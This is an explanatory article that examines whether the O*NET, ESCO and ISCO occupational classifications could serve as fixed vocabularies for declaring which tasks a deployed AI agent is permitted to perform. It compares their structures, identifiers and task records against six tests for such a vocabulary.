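# Can O*NET, ESCO and ISCO state which tasks an AI agent may perform?

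## What does it mean to bound an AI agent by its tasks?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent with the right tools can look up the order, refund the money and email the customer. There is no agreed definition stricter than this. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, notes this and lists common features instead: some independent planning and decision-making, and actions towards a goal that a user has set.

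An agent can take actions, so whoever deploys it has to decide which ones to allow. A deployment bound is a declared limit on what an agent may do in a given deployment. It applies to the deployment rather than the model, because the same model can be deployed with very different permissions. IMDA gives the example of a software-engineering agent. In one setting, it can search and read any file to find a fault, but cannot change files or access outside systems. In another, it can browse the web, write code, run tests and release new features.

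A deployer can bound an agent by naming the forbidden actions and permitting the rest, or by naming the permitted actions and forbidding the rest. The second approach, called an allow-list, is usually the better choice for agents. An agent whose main tool is a whole computer can do almost anything a person could do with it, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. A missing entry also tends to do less harm in an allow-list than in a list of prohibitions, because it results in a refused request rather than an action nobody anticipated.

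Tasks are an obvious unit for an allow-list because people already assign work by task. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, used them to limit an agent that answers its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent closes password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of requests, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

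That bounds the agent by task, and it presumably works well inside Dayos, since the people who named the request types also read them. The agent may handle "access requests" by itself but must never handle "permission modifications", yet granting someone access looks a lot like modifying a permission. Dayos no doubt knows how to tell the two apart, but an outsider with only the names to go on would get stuck quite quickly.

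Three public classifications describe human work in terms that no single company invented. O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, ESCO is the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations, and ISCO is the international standard for grouping occupations. The question is whether a deployer could use these terms to bound an agent's tasks in a way that a second party could check.

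### From roads to tasks

Engineers of automated vehicles have a well-developed version of this idea called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy of automated mobility, records this definition as the current consensus for driving systems and lists the usual kinds of restriction, including weather, geography, time of day and road type.

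Suppose a manufacturer builds a feature that drives a car only on divided motorways, at up to 110 km/h, when there is no ice or heavy rain. Each limit reflects a weakness in the machine. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in low sunlight and stopping distances that grow on water or ice. The manufacturer has to show that the car drives safely within the limits and detects when conditions such as ice take it outside them. It also has to show that the car then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to the driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk.

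Software agents do not encounter road conditions such as ice, so an agent's domain has to describe its data, accounts, customers and legal jurisdictions instead. The larger change is that the task itself varies. A car's task is always driving, so its makers can hold the task fixed and describe everything around it. The same office agent might summarise a contract in the morning and release a payment in the afternoon, so the task becomes another dimension of its domain. This dimension is hard to specify because nobody can measure a task as they measure temperature. For example, whether "reconcile the accounts" includes correcting a wrong entry depends on how the reader interprets the words.

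Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, carry the idea over to AI agents in banks and insurers. Conveying passengers between two points is a narrow job, they argue, and agents do so many other things that a single dimension will not do. They therefore describe the scope of a deployment D by four axes, one of which holds two sets:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

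T is the autonomy tier. It ranges from T0, where the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, where it acts without real-time approval and software blocks actions outside its limits. O is the operational design domain, which includes the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C is the set of controls around the agent, such as approval gates and spending caps.

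Tasks enter this scheme through O and the action sets. For O, Hsu and colleagues list fifty-two use cases in nine lines of business. For the action sets, they list twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard an action is to undo, from reading data through drafting, writing to internal records and moving funds to creating further agents. A bank could declare, for instance, that its alert-triage agent may read, analyse, write case notes and close cases, but may not move funds or file reports with a regulator. The claim about actions fails a test if the agent's credentials allow any class outside A⁺, so A⁺ works as an allow-list even though the bank must also write out the prohibited set. The claim about the domain fails if the agent carries on after leaving it. For example, a market research agent should refuse an instruction about margin calls.

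This is a working draft open for comment, and its use cases cover only finance. Hsu and colleagues think the approach could serve other industries, but experts in each would have to work out the details, especially for the operational design domain. The amount of work involved makes a public list that already covers the whole economy look attractive.

The same transfer is under way in robotics. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds authorisation rules and social norms to the usual physical conditions. It also pairs the domain with an "autonomy envelope", which sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's running example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on people in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure,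 so the system blocks that part of the plan. A closed room is easier to recognise than a forbidden kind of office work.

### Why the words have to come from a fixed list

Everyone who reads the declaration of an agent's bounds must understand it as its author did. A buyer wants to know what the product will do with the buyer's systems, an auditor has to compare the declaration with the logs, and a second developer may need to connect another agent without widening what the first one can reach. The standard way to give them the same understanding is a controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed, published list of terms from which the declaration's author must choose. Hsu and colleagues give the same reason for standardising their axes, which is that two institutions describing the same deployment should end up with the same description.

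AI agents are currently bounded mostly by free text. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's duties depend heavily on its "intended purpose", which the provider describes in its own instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call for an unambiguous description of scope, with clear, concrete limits that are consistent across all materials. A provider that rules out high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its marketing does not escape the high-risk class. The draft's general principles do not prescribe which terms to use in the description. Annex III of the Act does contain a fixed list of high-risk areas of use, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) places recruitment agents that work inside a company's applicant-tracking system under one of its entries. But that list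 determines which systems carry extra duties and does not cover the hundreds of ordinary tasks that a deployer might want to permit.

Software permissions have the opposite problem. In *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, Cruz (2026) proposed a format for the digital tokens that agents present when they ask another program to do something. The token carries a purpose, such as "research_and_draft_article", and a list of permitted actions, such as "search.web" and "cms.create_draft". The receiving server compares action names character by character, so "search.Web" and "search.web" count as different actions. A machine can check this perfectly, but the deployer invents the names, and another company might give the same action a different name or use the same name for a different action. Cruz also wants servers to reject requests that do not fit the declared purpose, but when the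 purpose is free text, each server must decide for itself what fits.

The draft was an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and the IETF now lists it as expired. An IETF working group did adopt a separate draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which continues under a new name.

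### Six tests for a vocabulary

A vocabulary used to set deployment bounds should pass six tests, because being fixed and public is not enough. A list of the world's birds is both, but it can't be used to specify an agent's tasks.

1. It covers the work. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, took the US occupational classification and O\*NET as its base and still had to add newer digital workflows that neither contained.
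2. Coders agree on its labels. Coding means assigning a label from the list to a piece of work, and *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* warns that people often confuse its label "analysis" with "investigation", so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on one log.
3. Permission for a broad label has a clear meaning for the narrower ones beneath it. If a bound permits "manage customer accounts", a reader has to know whether the agent may close one.
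4. Its identifiers survive revision. Every entry in O\*NET's *Task Statements* has a numeric ID, and a bound that cites such a number is safe only if the number still points to the same task after the next release.
5. Its units match those of agent work. "Resolve customer complaints" is one task for a clerk, but a deployer may split it among an agent that reads the mail, another that checks the order and a third that pays.
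6. Its labels carry enough information about what the agent may touch. "Prepare payroll reports" leaves open whether the agent may only read salaries or may also change them.

A UK government review on the alphagov site found that some ESCO skills are not distinct enough from one another, which makes jobs harder to define and compare. It concluded that a skills list for British use would need entries that do not overlap.

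Some failures on these tests are more serious than others. Under an allow-list, missing coverage forbids legitimate work, which is a nuisance but fairly safe. Poor agreement is worse, because what the agent may do then depends on who reads the bound. A weakness on the sixth test may be repairable by pairing each task with a second list, such as the twelve action classes of Hsu and colleagues. The tests also conflict with one another. Narrower labels make it clearer what an agent may touch, but they give coders more entries to tell apart. Hawkins describes a similar trade-off for cars, where a very detailed domain is precise but can grow too large to handle.

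### Whether anyone uses these lists as bounds

Researchers use all three classifications to study AI at work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches the instruction files, or "skills", that people publish for their agents to O\*NET tasks to see which work people are automating. It keeps 17,951 of 18,797 task statements, across 748 occupations. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates how far people could hand work over to agents. It mainly uses O\*NET tasks, but because these come from the United States, it also has a language model rate 8,229 ESCO skills in 424 ISCO unit groups, the narrowest ISCO category, as a check. The centre that runs O\*NET has also reviewed methods for indexing AI's impact on occupations.

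All of this is measurement, where a few wrong labels matter less than they do when limiting what an agent may do. If a model mislabels a few hundred of 18,000 tasks, an average across occupations may barely change, but one wrong label in an allow-list can permit a payment that should have been blocked. A classification's good record in labour statistics is therefore weak evidence that it can be used to set an agent's permissions.

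As of early December 2026, public web pages and research papers show no standard, law or product that uses O\*NET, ESCO or ISCO to grant or limit what an agent may do, though a company could be doing so privately. The nearest cases concern human workers. EU rules on EURES, the network of European employment services, require member states to supply vacancies and CVs with ESCO codes, or to adopt ESCO outright, so that software can match people to jobs across borders. The European Commission's *Implementation of ESCO* gives August 2021 as the deadline for mapping national lists to ESCO. So a legislature can impose one of these vocabularies on many countries, although a bad code in this system only gives somebody a poor job suggestion. SAP sells software for managing contract workers that recommends O\*NET codes for job postings.

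AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework* has a separate taxonomy of agent skills, which developers use to describe and find agents. Hsu and colleagues wrote their own list of the work that a bank might permit.

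## How does O*NET describe work?

The US Department of Labor's Employment and Training Administration publishes O\*NET (the Occupational Information Network) for free, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. A deployer could therefore copy its labels into a declaration without asking permission.

The department built O\*NET for job seekers, employers and the people who advise them. Career websites such as My Next Move use its data, and O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists the database's purposes as career exploration, workforce development and economic planning. In all of these uses, a label helps somebody find or describe a job.

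O\*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the department had published since the 1930s. Borman presented the new system as "an updated Dictionary of Occupational Titles" in a 1996 article that O\*NET (2021) includes in a bibliography. O\*NET lists fewer occupations than the dictionary did. According to SkillTRAN's *DOT*, a vendor's history of the two systems, this is because the White House budget office required federal agencies to align their data with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which has fewer occupations. O\*NET adds more than a hundred occupations to the SOC's list. It now has 1,016 and collects detailed data on 923 of them.

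### From generalized activities to tasks

O\*NET describes work at four levels. The broadest level is generalized work activities, such as "Processing Information", followed by intermediate and then detailed work activities. Different occupations share the activities at these three levels. The narrowest level is task statements, each describing one thing that workers in a single occupation do.

| Level | Entries | Release | Example |
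| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | 30.3 (May 2026) | Processing Information |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | 30.3 (May 2026) | Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | 30.3 (May 2026) | Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data |
| Task statement | 18,838 | 31.0 (August 2026) | Check figures, postings, and documents for correct entry, mathematical accuracy, and proper codes |

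The counts of intermediate and detailed activities come from O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), which documents the May release. Release 31.0, the newest as of early December 2026, has 42 more task statements than the May release. Analysts also revised the detailed activities of 205 occupations for it, so the count of 2,087 detailed activities may have changed slightly.

The example in the table comes from the work of bookkeeping clerks. Singulariki's *Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data*, a page on an independent website that draws on O\*NET, gives the path through the upper three levels. O\*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists that detailed activity among the occupation's twenty, along with 28 tasks. The profile lists activities and tasks separately, but "Check figures, postings, and documents" is clearly the kind of task that the activity covers.

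The labels at the top are very broad. O\*NET rates every occupation it surveys on all 41 generalized activities, so bookkeepers get a score even for drafting technical devices (2 out of 100). At that level, whether an occupation includes an activity is a matter of degree. A bound that permitted "Processing Information" would exclude very little office work, because the official definition covers compiling, coding, calculating, auditing and verifying data of any kind.

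At lower levels, the labels are narrower but also more alike. Singulariki's *Evaluate the quality or accuracy of data* lists four other activities under the same intermediate activity as the one in the table: "Verify accuracy of financial information", "Verify accuracy of records", "Verify accuracy of data" and "Check data for recording errors". An agent that checks the total on an invoice could arguably be doing any of the five.

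### Where the tree stops

The three levels of work activities form a tree, in which each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity and each intermediate activity belongs to exactly one generalized activity. Each activity's identifier begins with the identifier of its parent. For example, "Study details of musical compositions" (4.A.1.a.1.a.2) is under "Study details of artistic productions" (4.A.1.a.1.a), which is under "Getting Information" (4.A.1.a.1). A program can therefore use a broad activity's identifier to find all the narrower activities under it, without interpreting their wording.

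Task statements don't fit into this tree. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation but can fall under several detailed activities, and each detailed activity covers several tasks. Task 6825, for adult education instructors, reads "Observe and evaluate students' work to determine progress and make suggestions for improvement." O\*NET's analysts put it under both "Monitor student performance" and "Evaluate student work", which have different parents at every level. The first falls under the generalized activity "Monitoring Processes, Materials, or Surroundings" and the second under "Judging the Qualities of Objects, Services, or People". O\*NET groups the generalized activities under four headings, and it puts monitoring under information input and judging under mental processes.

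Most O\*NET tasks are probably linked to only one detailed work activity (DWA). In the May release, 23,850 links joined 18,796 tasks to 2,087 DWAs, an average of about 1.3 DWAs per task and 11 tasks per DWA. The file that holds these links, *Tasks to DWAs*, grew to 24,087 rows in the August release.

A single detailed activity can cover tasks in many occupations. By Singulariki's count, "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data" covers 30 tasks in 17 occupations, and the intermediate activity above it covers tasks in 86 occupations. This helps a deployer whose agent does similar checks for several departments, because one label can replace a long list of tasks. But unless the declaration also names an occupation, the deployer permits all 30 tasks, including those from occupations that nobody had in mind.

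The many-to-many links also make it unclear whether permitting a broad activity permits the tasks under it. Suppose a school permits its agent to "Monitor student performance" and says nothing about "Evaluate student work". Task 6825 falls under both. O\*NET has no rule for whether permission for just one activity is enough. It has never needed such a rule, because a job seeker who searches for either activity should find the instructor's job.

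The wording of an O\*NET label does not always show which level it comes from. "Maintain inventory records" is both a task statement for bookkeeping clerks and an identically worded detailed work activity. The task covers only the inventory records that a bookkeeper keeps, while the activity covers those records wherever O\*NET's analysts have linked it. A declaration that uses O\*NET terms to state what an AI agent may do would therefore have to cite identifiers as well as wording.

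### Detailed activities came from job applications

The detailed activities look like the most promising level for limiting what an AI agent may do, because they are narrower than "Processing Information" and are not tied to one occupation. They exist because earlier users also wanted descriptions at this middle level. According to O\*NET's archived notes on its files, they come from a set of statements called Labor Exchange Skills, which the Department of Labor developed for its online job services.

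According to that project's final report, *Labor Exchange Skills Project* (Dietrich, Hendrickson-Larson and colleagues, 2002), the department wanted software to help applicants write résumés and employers write job orders, but the generalized activities were too broad for this and the task statements too specific. Before O\*NET existed, Oregon had written about 2,000 skill statements to help people match themselves to occupations, but these left gaps when analysts tried to link them to O\*NET's occupations. A professor in Illinois had graduate students read the tasks and write more statements to fill the gaps. By the end there were about 4,400 statements, many of which were unclear, duplicated others or applied to only one occupation.

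Three part-time analysts, together equal to about one full-time post, cleaned up these statements between October 2000 and June 2002. They flagged statements with vague meanings, unfamiliar words, or several verbs or objects that might cross different areas of work, and merged statements that meant nearly the same thing. Then, for each of 974 occupations, they compared the list of tasks with the statements already attached to the occupation. If none of those covered a task, they looked for one elsewhere in the existing set, and wrote a new one only if it could apply to several occupations. They finished with a little over 2,300 statements.

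Dietrich and colleagues required each statement to relate to several occupations, connect to O\*NET's occupations and wider model, describe meaningful work, be broader than a task but narrower than a generalized activity, and make sense on its own. A bound needs something close to the last criterion, because an auditor may see the label without the job description around it. The project also emphasized removing duplicates, which would help coders agree, but today's list has several entries for verifying financial data, which suggests that some duplication remains.

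The criteria did not include what a worker could damage or gain access to. For example, one of the bookkeepers' current detailed activities is "Prepare cash for deposit or disbursement". On a résumé, this describes one skill, and splitting it would be fussy. But a deposit puts money into the company's own account, while a disbursement pays it to someone else, so a deployer may well want to allow an agent to handle only deposits.

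O\*NET has reworked the list since 2002. The current three-level structure dates from release 18.1, and some of the links between tasks and activities are still dated March 2014. Analysts linked tasks to activities using their own judgement rather than survey data. The file records a date and a source for each link, but no rating of how well the task fits the activity.

### What a task record contains

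Each row of the *Task Statements* file is a record of one task. One of them, in a recent release, reads as follows.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| O\*NET-SOC code | 17-2112.01 |
| Task ID | 16393 |
| Task | Collect data through direct observation of work activities or witnessing the conduct of tests. |
| Task type | Core |
| Incumbents responding | 20 |
| Date | 08/2024 |
| Domain source | Occupational Expert |

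The code identifies the occupation, here human factors engineers, who study how people interact with equipment and workplaces. Its first six digits are the SOC code for industrial engineers, and the ".01" marks a specialism that O\*NET added. The task ID does not show the task's place in the hierarchy, so finding the activities that task 16393 belongs to means looking it up in the file of links. The date is when O\*NET last updated the data. Some entries are many years old, which matters a lot for a bound that relies on them.

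O\*NET's data come mainly from "incumbents", the people who currently hold the job. The programme samples businesses and asks workers there to fill in questionnaires. For some occupations, it instead surveys occupational experts, whom it finds with help from professional associations. In a supporting statement for the survey, O\*NET (2024) reported that it had sampled more businesses and used experts more to offset falling response rates. The twenty respondents in the record above were experts, despite the name of the field.

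The workers and experts mostly rate statements that analysts have already written. Workers can also propose tasks they think are missing, and analysts combine these with research on new technologies and information from professional associations. The results go into a separate file, O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks*, which holds 338 new or revised statements for future surveys. A revised statement carries the ID of the task it would replace, but a new one has no ID. The new statement "Conduct blood typing and antibody screening" had no ID in May 2026, so a laboratory that wanted to permit this task could identify it only by quoting the statement.

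### Relevance, importance and frequency

The questionnaires yield three ratings for each task. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is the average of their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Frequency is the percentage of them who do the task at each of seven rates, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more".

For task 23756, which belongs to shuttle drivers and chauffeurs, all 66 respondents considered the task relevant, and its average importance rating was 4.84. About 83% did it daily and 7% hourly or more often. These percentages are imprecise. With 61 people answering the question about frequency, the 95% confidence interval for "daily" runs from 50% to 96%. O\*NET publishes these intervals for workers' ratings and flags the least precise ones, but some experts' ratings, such as those for marine engineers, have no standard error.

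O\*NET's website converts importance to a scale from 0 to 100, using

score = 100 × (average − 1) / 4

so an average of 3.0 appears as 50. Relevance and importance together decide the task type. According to O\*NET, a task is core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3.0. Any other rated task is supplemental.

Under this rule, a task can score high on importance and still be supplemental. In O\*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, "Prepare and process payroll information" is supplemental even though its importance score of 93 is the second highest in the occupation. It must have fallen short on relevance, presumably because many bookkeepers don't handle payroll. All fifteen of the occupation's supplemental tasks must have fallen short in the same way, since none scores below 64 for importance.

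O*NET's core and supplemental categories describe what is typical of the human job, and they can't be used to tell which tasks are risky. For bookkeepers, "Receive, record, and bank cash, checks, and vouchers" is core and "Prepare trial balances of books" is supplemental, because more bookkeepers handle cash than draw up trial balances. If a deployer let an agent do core tasks alone and required approval for supplemental ones, a bookkeeping agent could bank cash without asking but would need a person's approval to prepare a trial balance.

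Not every task has ratings. O\*NET collects data on 923 occupations, but its *Task Ratings* file covers 911 in the August release. In the May release, analysts supplied the tasks for cardiologists, which had no number of respondents or task type. A bound could still cite these tasks by their IDs, but nobody had yet surveyed cardiologists about whether the list was right.

### What O*NET records only for the whole job

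O\*NET collects information about risk through its questions on "work context". One question is how a worker's decisions usually affect other people or the employer's reputation and finances. Among bookkeeping clerks, 42% answered "very important results" and 27% "minor results". Another question is how serious it would be if the worker made a mistake that was hard to correct. Among the clerks, 26% said it would be serious, 21% fairly serious and 32% not serious at all.

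Dayos asked a similar question about each type of request when it set the limits of its IT agent, but O\*NET asks only once, about the entire job. Filing a letter and writing a cheque to the tax office therefore share one set of answers. The clerks may well disagree because their daily work differs, but readers can't trace the disagreement to particular tasks from the published figures. The question about how much freedom workers have to make decisions has the same limitation. If it were asked about each task, the answers might suggest where an agent needs a person's approval.

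O\*NET also lists the software used in each occupation. The bookkeepers' profile includes QuickBooks, SAP, Microsoft Outlook and dozens of other products, but it doesn't link any of them to a particular task. It therefore doesn't show whether someone who reconciles bank records needs payroll software or email. This is a serious gap for an agent, because its access to software largely determines what it can do. O\*NET provides no way to get from the task "Reconcile records of bank transactions" to a list of permitted systems, or from that list to permission to read or change the records.

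The programme is revising the work context part of the database. In a September 2026 technical report, it proposed expanding work context from 57 elements to 81 in a future release. The new elements all describe features of occupations, including remote work, digital collaboration and electronic performance monitoring.

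## How do ESCO and ISCO describe work?

O\*NET gives each task its own record. ISCO, the International Standard Classification of Occupations, does not, because it sorts whole jobs and mentions tasks only to explain what a group of jobs involves. ESCO, the European classification, takes the upper levels of its occupations from ISCO and adds a large list of skills. A deployer who uses ISCO or ESCO to say what an AI agent may do therefore has to work with occupations or skills, which are not the same as tasks.

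The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, maintains ISCO. A meeting of experts in Geneva adopted the current version, ISCO-08, in December 2007. *Report of the International Labour Organization* (2007), written for the UN Statistical Commission, lists ISCO's main purposes. ISCO lets countries exchange comparable data about occupations and gives them a model for their own classifications. Countries without a classification can use ISCO to code jobs directly.

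A census office needs one code for each job but not a full account of what the worker does. Governments also use occupational classifications to match job seekers with vacancies, report industrial accidents and manage labour migration, so a code can affect individuals. But in these uses the code describes a job that somebody has or wants, and nobody consults it to find out which tasks the worker may perform.

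### How ISCO sorts jobs

ISCO-08 has four levels, and every code contains the code of the group above it.

| Level | Number of groups | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major group | 10 | 4 Clerical support workers |
| Sub-major group | 43 | 43 Numerical and material recording clerks |
| Minor group | 130 | 431 Numerical clerks |
| Unit group | 436 | 4311 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks |

Badre (2022) gives the counts in *Revision of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)* and adds that the 436 unit groups can hold every job in the world. This is partly because some groups are for jobs that fit nowhere else, such as 4419, "Clerical support workers not elsewhere classified". Statisticians need such groups, but if 4419 were used to limit what an AI agent may do, it would permit any clerical work the other codes leave out.

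Because each ISCO code begins with its parent group's code, readers can also catch mistakes in how the groups are arranged. IHE's *International Classification Of Occupations 2008* (2024), a copy of the list for health records software, puts minor group 723, "Machinery Mechanics and Repairers", one level too low, among the unit groups for blacksmiths and toolmakers. A program that relied on the layout instead of the digits would file car mechanics (7231) under blacksmiths.

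The ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) defines a job as a set of tasks and duties for one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. ISCO groups occupations by skill level and skill specialisation. Skill level depends on how complex and varied the tasks are. The ILO judges this from the nature of the work, the formal education it requires, and the training or experience a worker needs. Since 2007 it has given the nature of the work more weight than formal education. ISCO has only four skill levels, and with few exceptions an occupation's major group determines its level.

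In ISCO, skill specialisation covers the field of knowledge, the tools and machinery, the materials, and the goods or services that the job produces. ISCO uses tools to distinguish occupations, such as welders from tailors, but its codes don't list the tools a worker may use.

ISCO can separate jobs by skill level even when they share much of their work. It puts bookkeeping clerks in unit group 4311 and bookkeepers in 3313, "Accounting associate professionals". The definition of 4311 includes checking figures and documents for errors. The definition of 3313, as reproduced by World Of Taxonomy, a website that republishes classifications, includes verifying documents and records of payments. An agent that compares an invoice with a payment could therefore be doing either job. The distinction makes sense for people, since the bookkeeper also prepares financial statements and supervises the clerks.

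The European Commission's *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)* notes that ISCO's groups do not overlap. This is true of jobs, since each gets one code, but the same task can appear in several groups. Different classifications can also place the same task under different occupations. ISCO has a separate unit group for payroll clerks (4313), while O\*NET includes "Prepare and process payroll information" among the tasks of bookkeeping clerks. A European auditor might therefore object to a bookkeeping agent preparing payroll, while an American auditor might not.

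Authority is also not one of ISCO's criteria for grouping jobs. *MASCO 1998* (Ministry of Human Resources, Malaysia, 1998), a national adaptation of the previous ISCO, places people who do similar main tasks in the same group whatever their authority, responsibility or experience, so a chief civil engineer is classified as a civil engineer. ISCO has separate groups for managers, but within a group the code does not distinguish the person who drafts a decision from the person who signs it. For an AI agent, the authority to sign may be the main thing a deployer wants to limit.

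### The tasks in a group's definition

A unit group's definition gives a general description, then typical tasks, examples of occupations in the group, and similar occupations that belong elsewhere. Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 4311 Accounting And Bookkeeping Clerks* reproduces one such definition, which describes people who do "any combination of routine calculating, posting and verifying duties". It then lists five tasks, from checking figures to compiling financial reports.

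The first task ISCO lists is "checking figures, postings and documents for correct entry, mathematical accuracy and proper codes". This is almost word for word the O\*NET task statement for bookkeeping clerks. O\*NET gives the task a numeric ID, ratings from workers and links to broader activities. ISCO gives it the letter (a), which only marks its place in the paragraph. If the ILO inserted another task above it, (a) would become (b), and the ILO plans to update the task lists in the revision due in 2028.

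A deployer could still cite code 4311 and quote the sentence. The quotation would then set the limit, and the code would only identify its source. That may be better than inventing the wording, but it loses much of the benefit of a controlled vocabulary, which lets a program look up each label without comparing sentences.

The lists are also deliberately incomplete. They begin with "Tasks include" because a coder needs only enough examples to recognise the job. The Maldives Ministry of Finance similarly says that the definitions in its public service classification, which has the same four-level structure, summarise the main tasks of each group. If an agent did something missing from its group's list, an auditor could not conclude from the list alone that the agent had exceeded its bound.

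### ESCO's occupations and skills

The European Commission began developing ESCO in 2013 so that employers, job seekers and training providers could use the same terms across Europe. As of June 2025, ESCO had 3,039 occupations in its occupations pillar and 13,939 skills and knowledge concepts in its skills pillar (Losappio, 2025, *ESCO*).

ESCO's occupations pillar extends the ISCO hierarchy. Each ESCO occupation belongs to exactly one ISCO unit group and can be no broader than that group. In the European Commission's example, ISCO narrows from technicians and associate professionals (3) to information and communications technicians (35), telecommunications and broadcasting technicians (352), and broadcasting and audiovisual technicians (3521). ESCO then adds "audio-visual technician" (3521.1) and, under it, "sound operator" (3521.1.11).

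Software that converts between ESCO and ISCO needs to account for this difference in breadth. World Of Taxonomy's *ISCO-08 4311 to ESCO Occupations* lists two ESCO occupations under group 4311, accounting and bookkeeping clerks, and calls both "official equivalences". Two different occupations can't both be equivalent to the whole group. If a deployer permitted an agent to do the work of one occupation and a program replaced that occupation with 4311, the agent would also be permitted to do the work of the other.

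The tree of occupations ends at entries like "sound operator", which link to entries in the skills pillar. The sound operator's skills include running the sound during a live show and adapting to what the artists want. ESCO marks each link as essential or optional. The occupation usually requires an essential skill wherever the person works, while the need for an optional skill depends on the employer, the country or the working conditions. Like O\*NET's core and supplemental labels for tasks, these labels describe what is typical and don't indicate risk.

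One skill can have links to many occupations, and it can be essential for one and optional for another. ESCO therefore also gives skills a reusability level, which shows how widely they apply:

- transversal skills, which are useful in almost any work
- cross-sector skills, which several industries use
- sector-specific skills, which several occupations in one industry use
- occupation-specific skills, which belong to one occupation or a narrow specialism

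This helps a deployer judge how far a permission might reach. A transversal skill gives a reader almost no idea of the setting where the agent will work, so the declaration would have to specify it. Reach is not a measure of potential harm, because a skill used in only one occupation could involve releasing large payments, while a transversal skill might only involve working in a team.

ESCO's skills pillar has its own hierarchy. The Taxonomy Oversight Group's *Taxonomy Evaluation Document*, a UK government review, lists its four parts as knowledge, skills, transversal skills, and language skills and knowledge. ESCO also has a separate collection of digital skills. The review criticised ESCO's overlapping skills and found seventeen terms related to arranging music therapy sessions in version 1.1. If a clinic put only one of these terms on an agent's allow-list, a literal reading would forbid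 the other sixteen, even though they might all describe the same work. The reviewers still endorsed ESCO in March 2022 and praised its detailed skill descriptions.

ESCO's identifiers are probably its best feature for a deployment bound. Each occupation and skill has a permanent identifier in the form of a web address. The European Commission says that it never edits these identifiers, whereas number codes can change when a skill moves to another group. O\*NET's codes for work activities contain the parent activity's code, so they too can change if an activity moves to another parent. An ESCO identifier doesn't show a skill's position in the hierarchy, so a program has to look that up separately.

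The same identifier also works in every ESCO language. Losappio counts 28, which are the EU's official languages plus Icelandic, Norwegian, Ukrainian and Arabic. Each entry has a preferred term and alternative terms in each language. A Portuguese deployer could therefore declare a skill that a Polish customer reads in Polish, without translating the declaration. The Commission advises users not to change the official terms and descriptions, but allows it if they label the result as modified. A careful auditor would use the identifier to look up the official text, since the deployer's copy might be worded differently.

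### What the labels would mean for software

A task is something done, a skill is something a person can do, and an occupation is a set of similar jobs. An employer usually hires a person for a job, checks that they have the skills, and then gives them the tasks, but software can be given a task without being hired for a job or having its skills checked.

A task label can be used fairly directly as a permission. If an agent may "check figures, postings, and documents", an auditor can search its log for actions outside that description. People may still interpret the words differently, but they know that the question is about what the agent did.

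A skill label most naturally describes capability. Suppose a deployer declares that its agent has the skill of checking accounting records. A buyer could test this by giving the agent ledgers with known errors, but a good score would not show whether the agent is permitted to open the buyer's own ledger. Leaving a skill out of the declaration also doesn't remove the ability, so a model that can write software still can when a company deploys it to answer customers' emails.

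The deployer could get around this by declaring that the agent "may exercise" a skill. This works reasonably well for the many ESCO skills that already read like tasks, such as "manage musical staff", but badly for the rest of the pillar. Knowledge concepts name subjects, so permission to exercise knowledge of accounting law leaves it unclear whether the agent may answer a question about it, file a tax return or do both. ESCO's first version also used "attitudes and values" as one of its four headings for transversal skills, and an auditor would probably struggle to tell from a log whether an agent had exceeded its permission to exercise an attitude.

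In ESCO's definitions, the Commission describes a skill as the use of methods or instruments "in relation to defined tasks", and a competence as the broader ability to deal with new situations in an independent and self-directed way. This is close to the difference between an agent that follows a set procedure and one that decides for itself how to proceed. But ESCO does not record which of its entries are skills and which are competences, so a deployer can't use it to permit only skills.

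An occupation label could mean that the agent may do anything people in that occupation do. For ISCO code 4311, accounting and bookkeeping clerks, this would include issuing invoices as well as checking them, since the clerks do any combination of their duties. The label would also leave out the limits that normally come with a human job, such as a manager, a contract and fixed hours. ISCO defines a job as the work of one person, but a deployer can run a thousand copies of the same agent.

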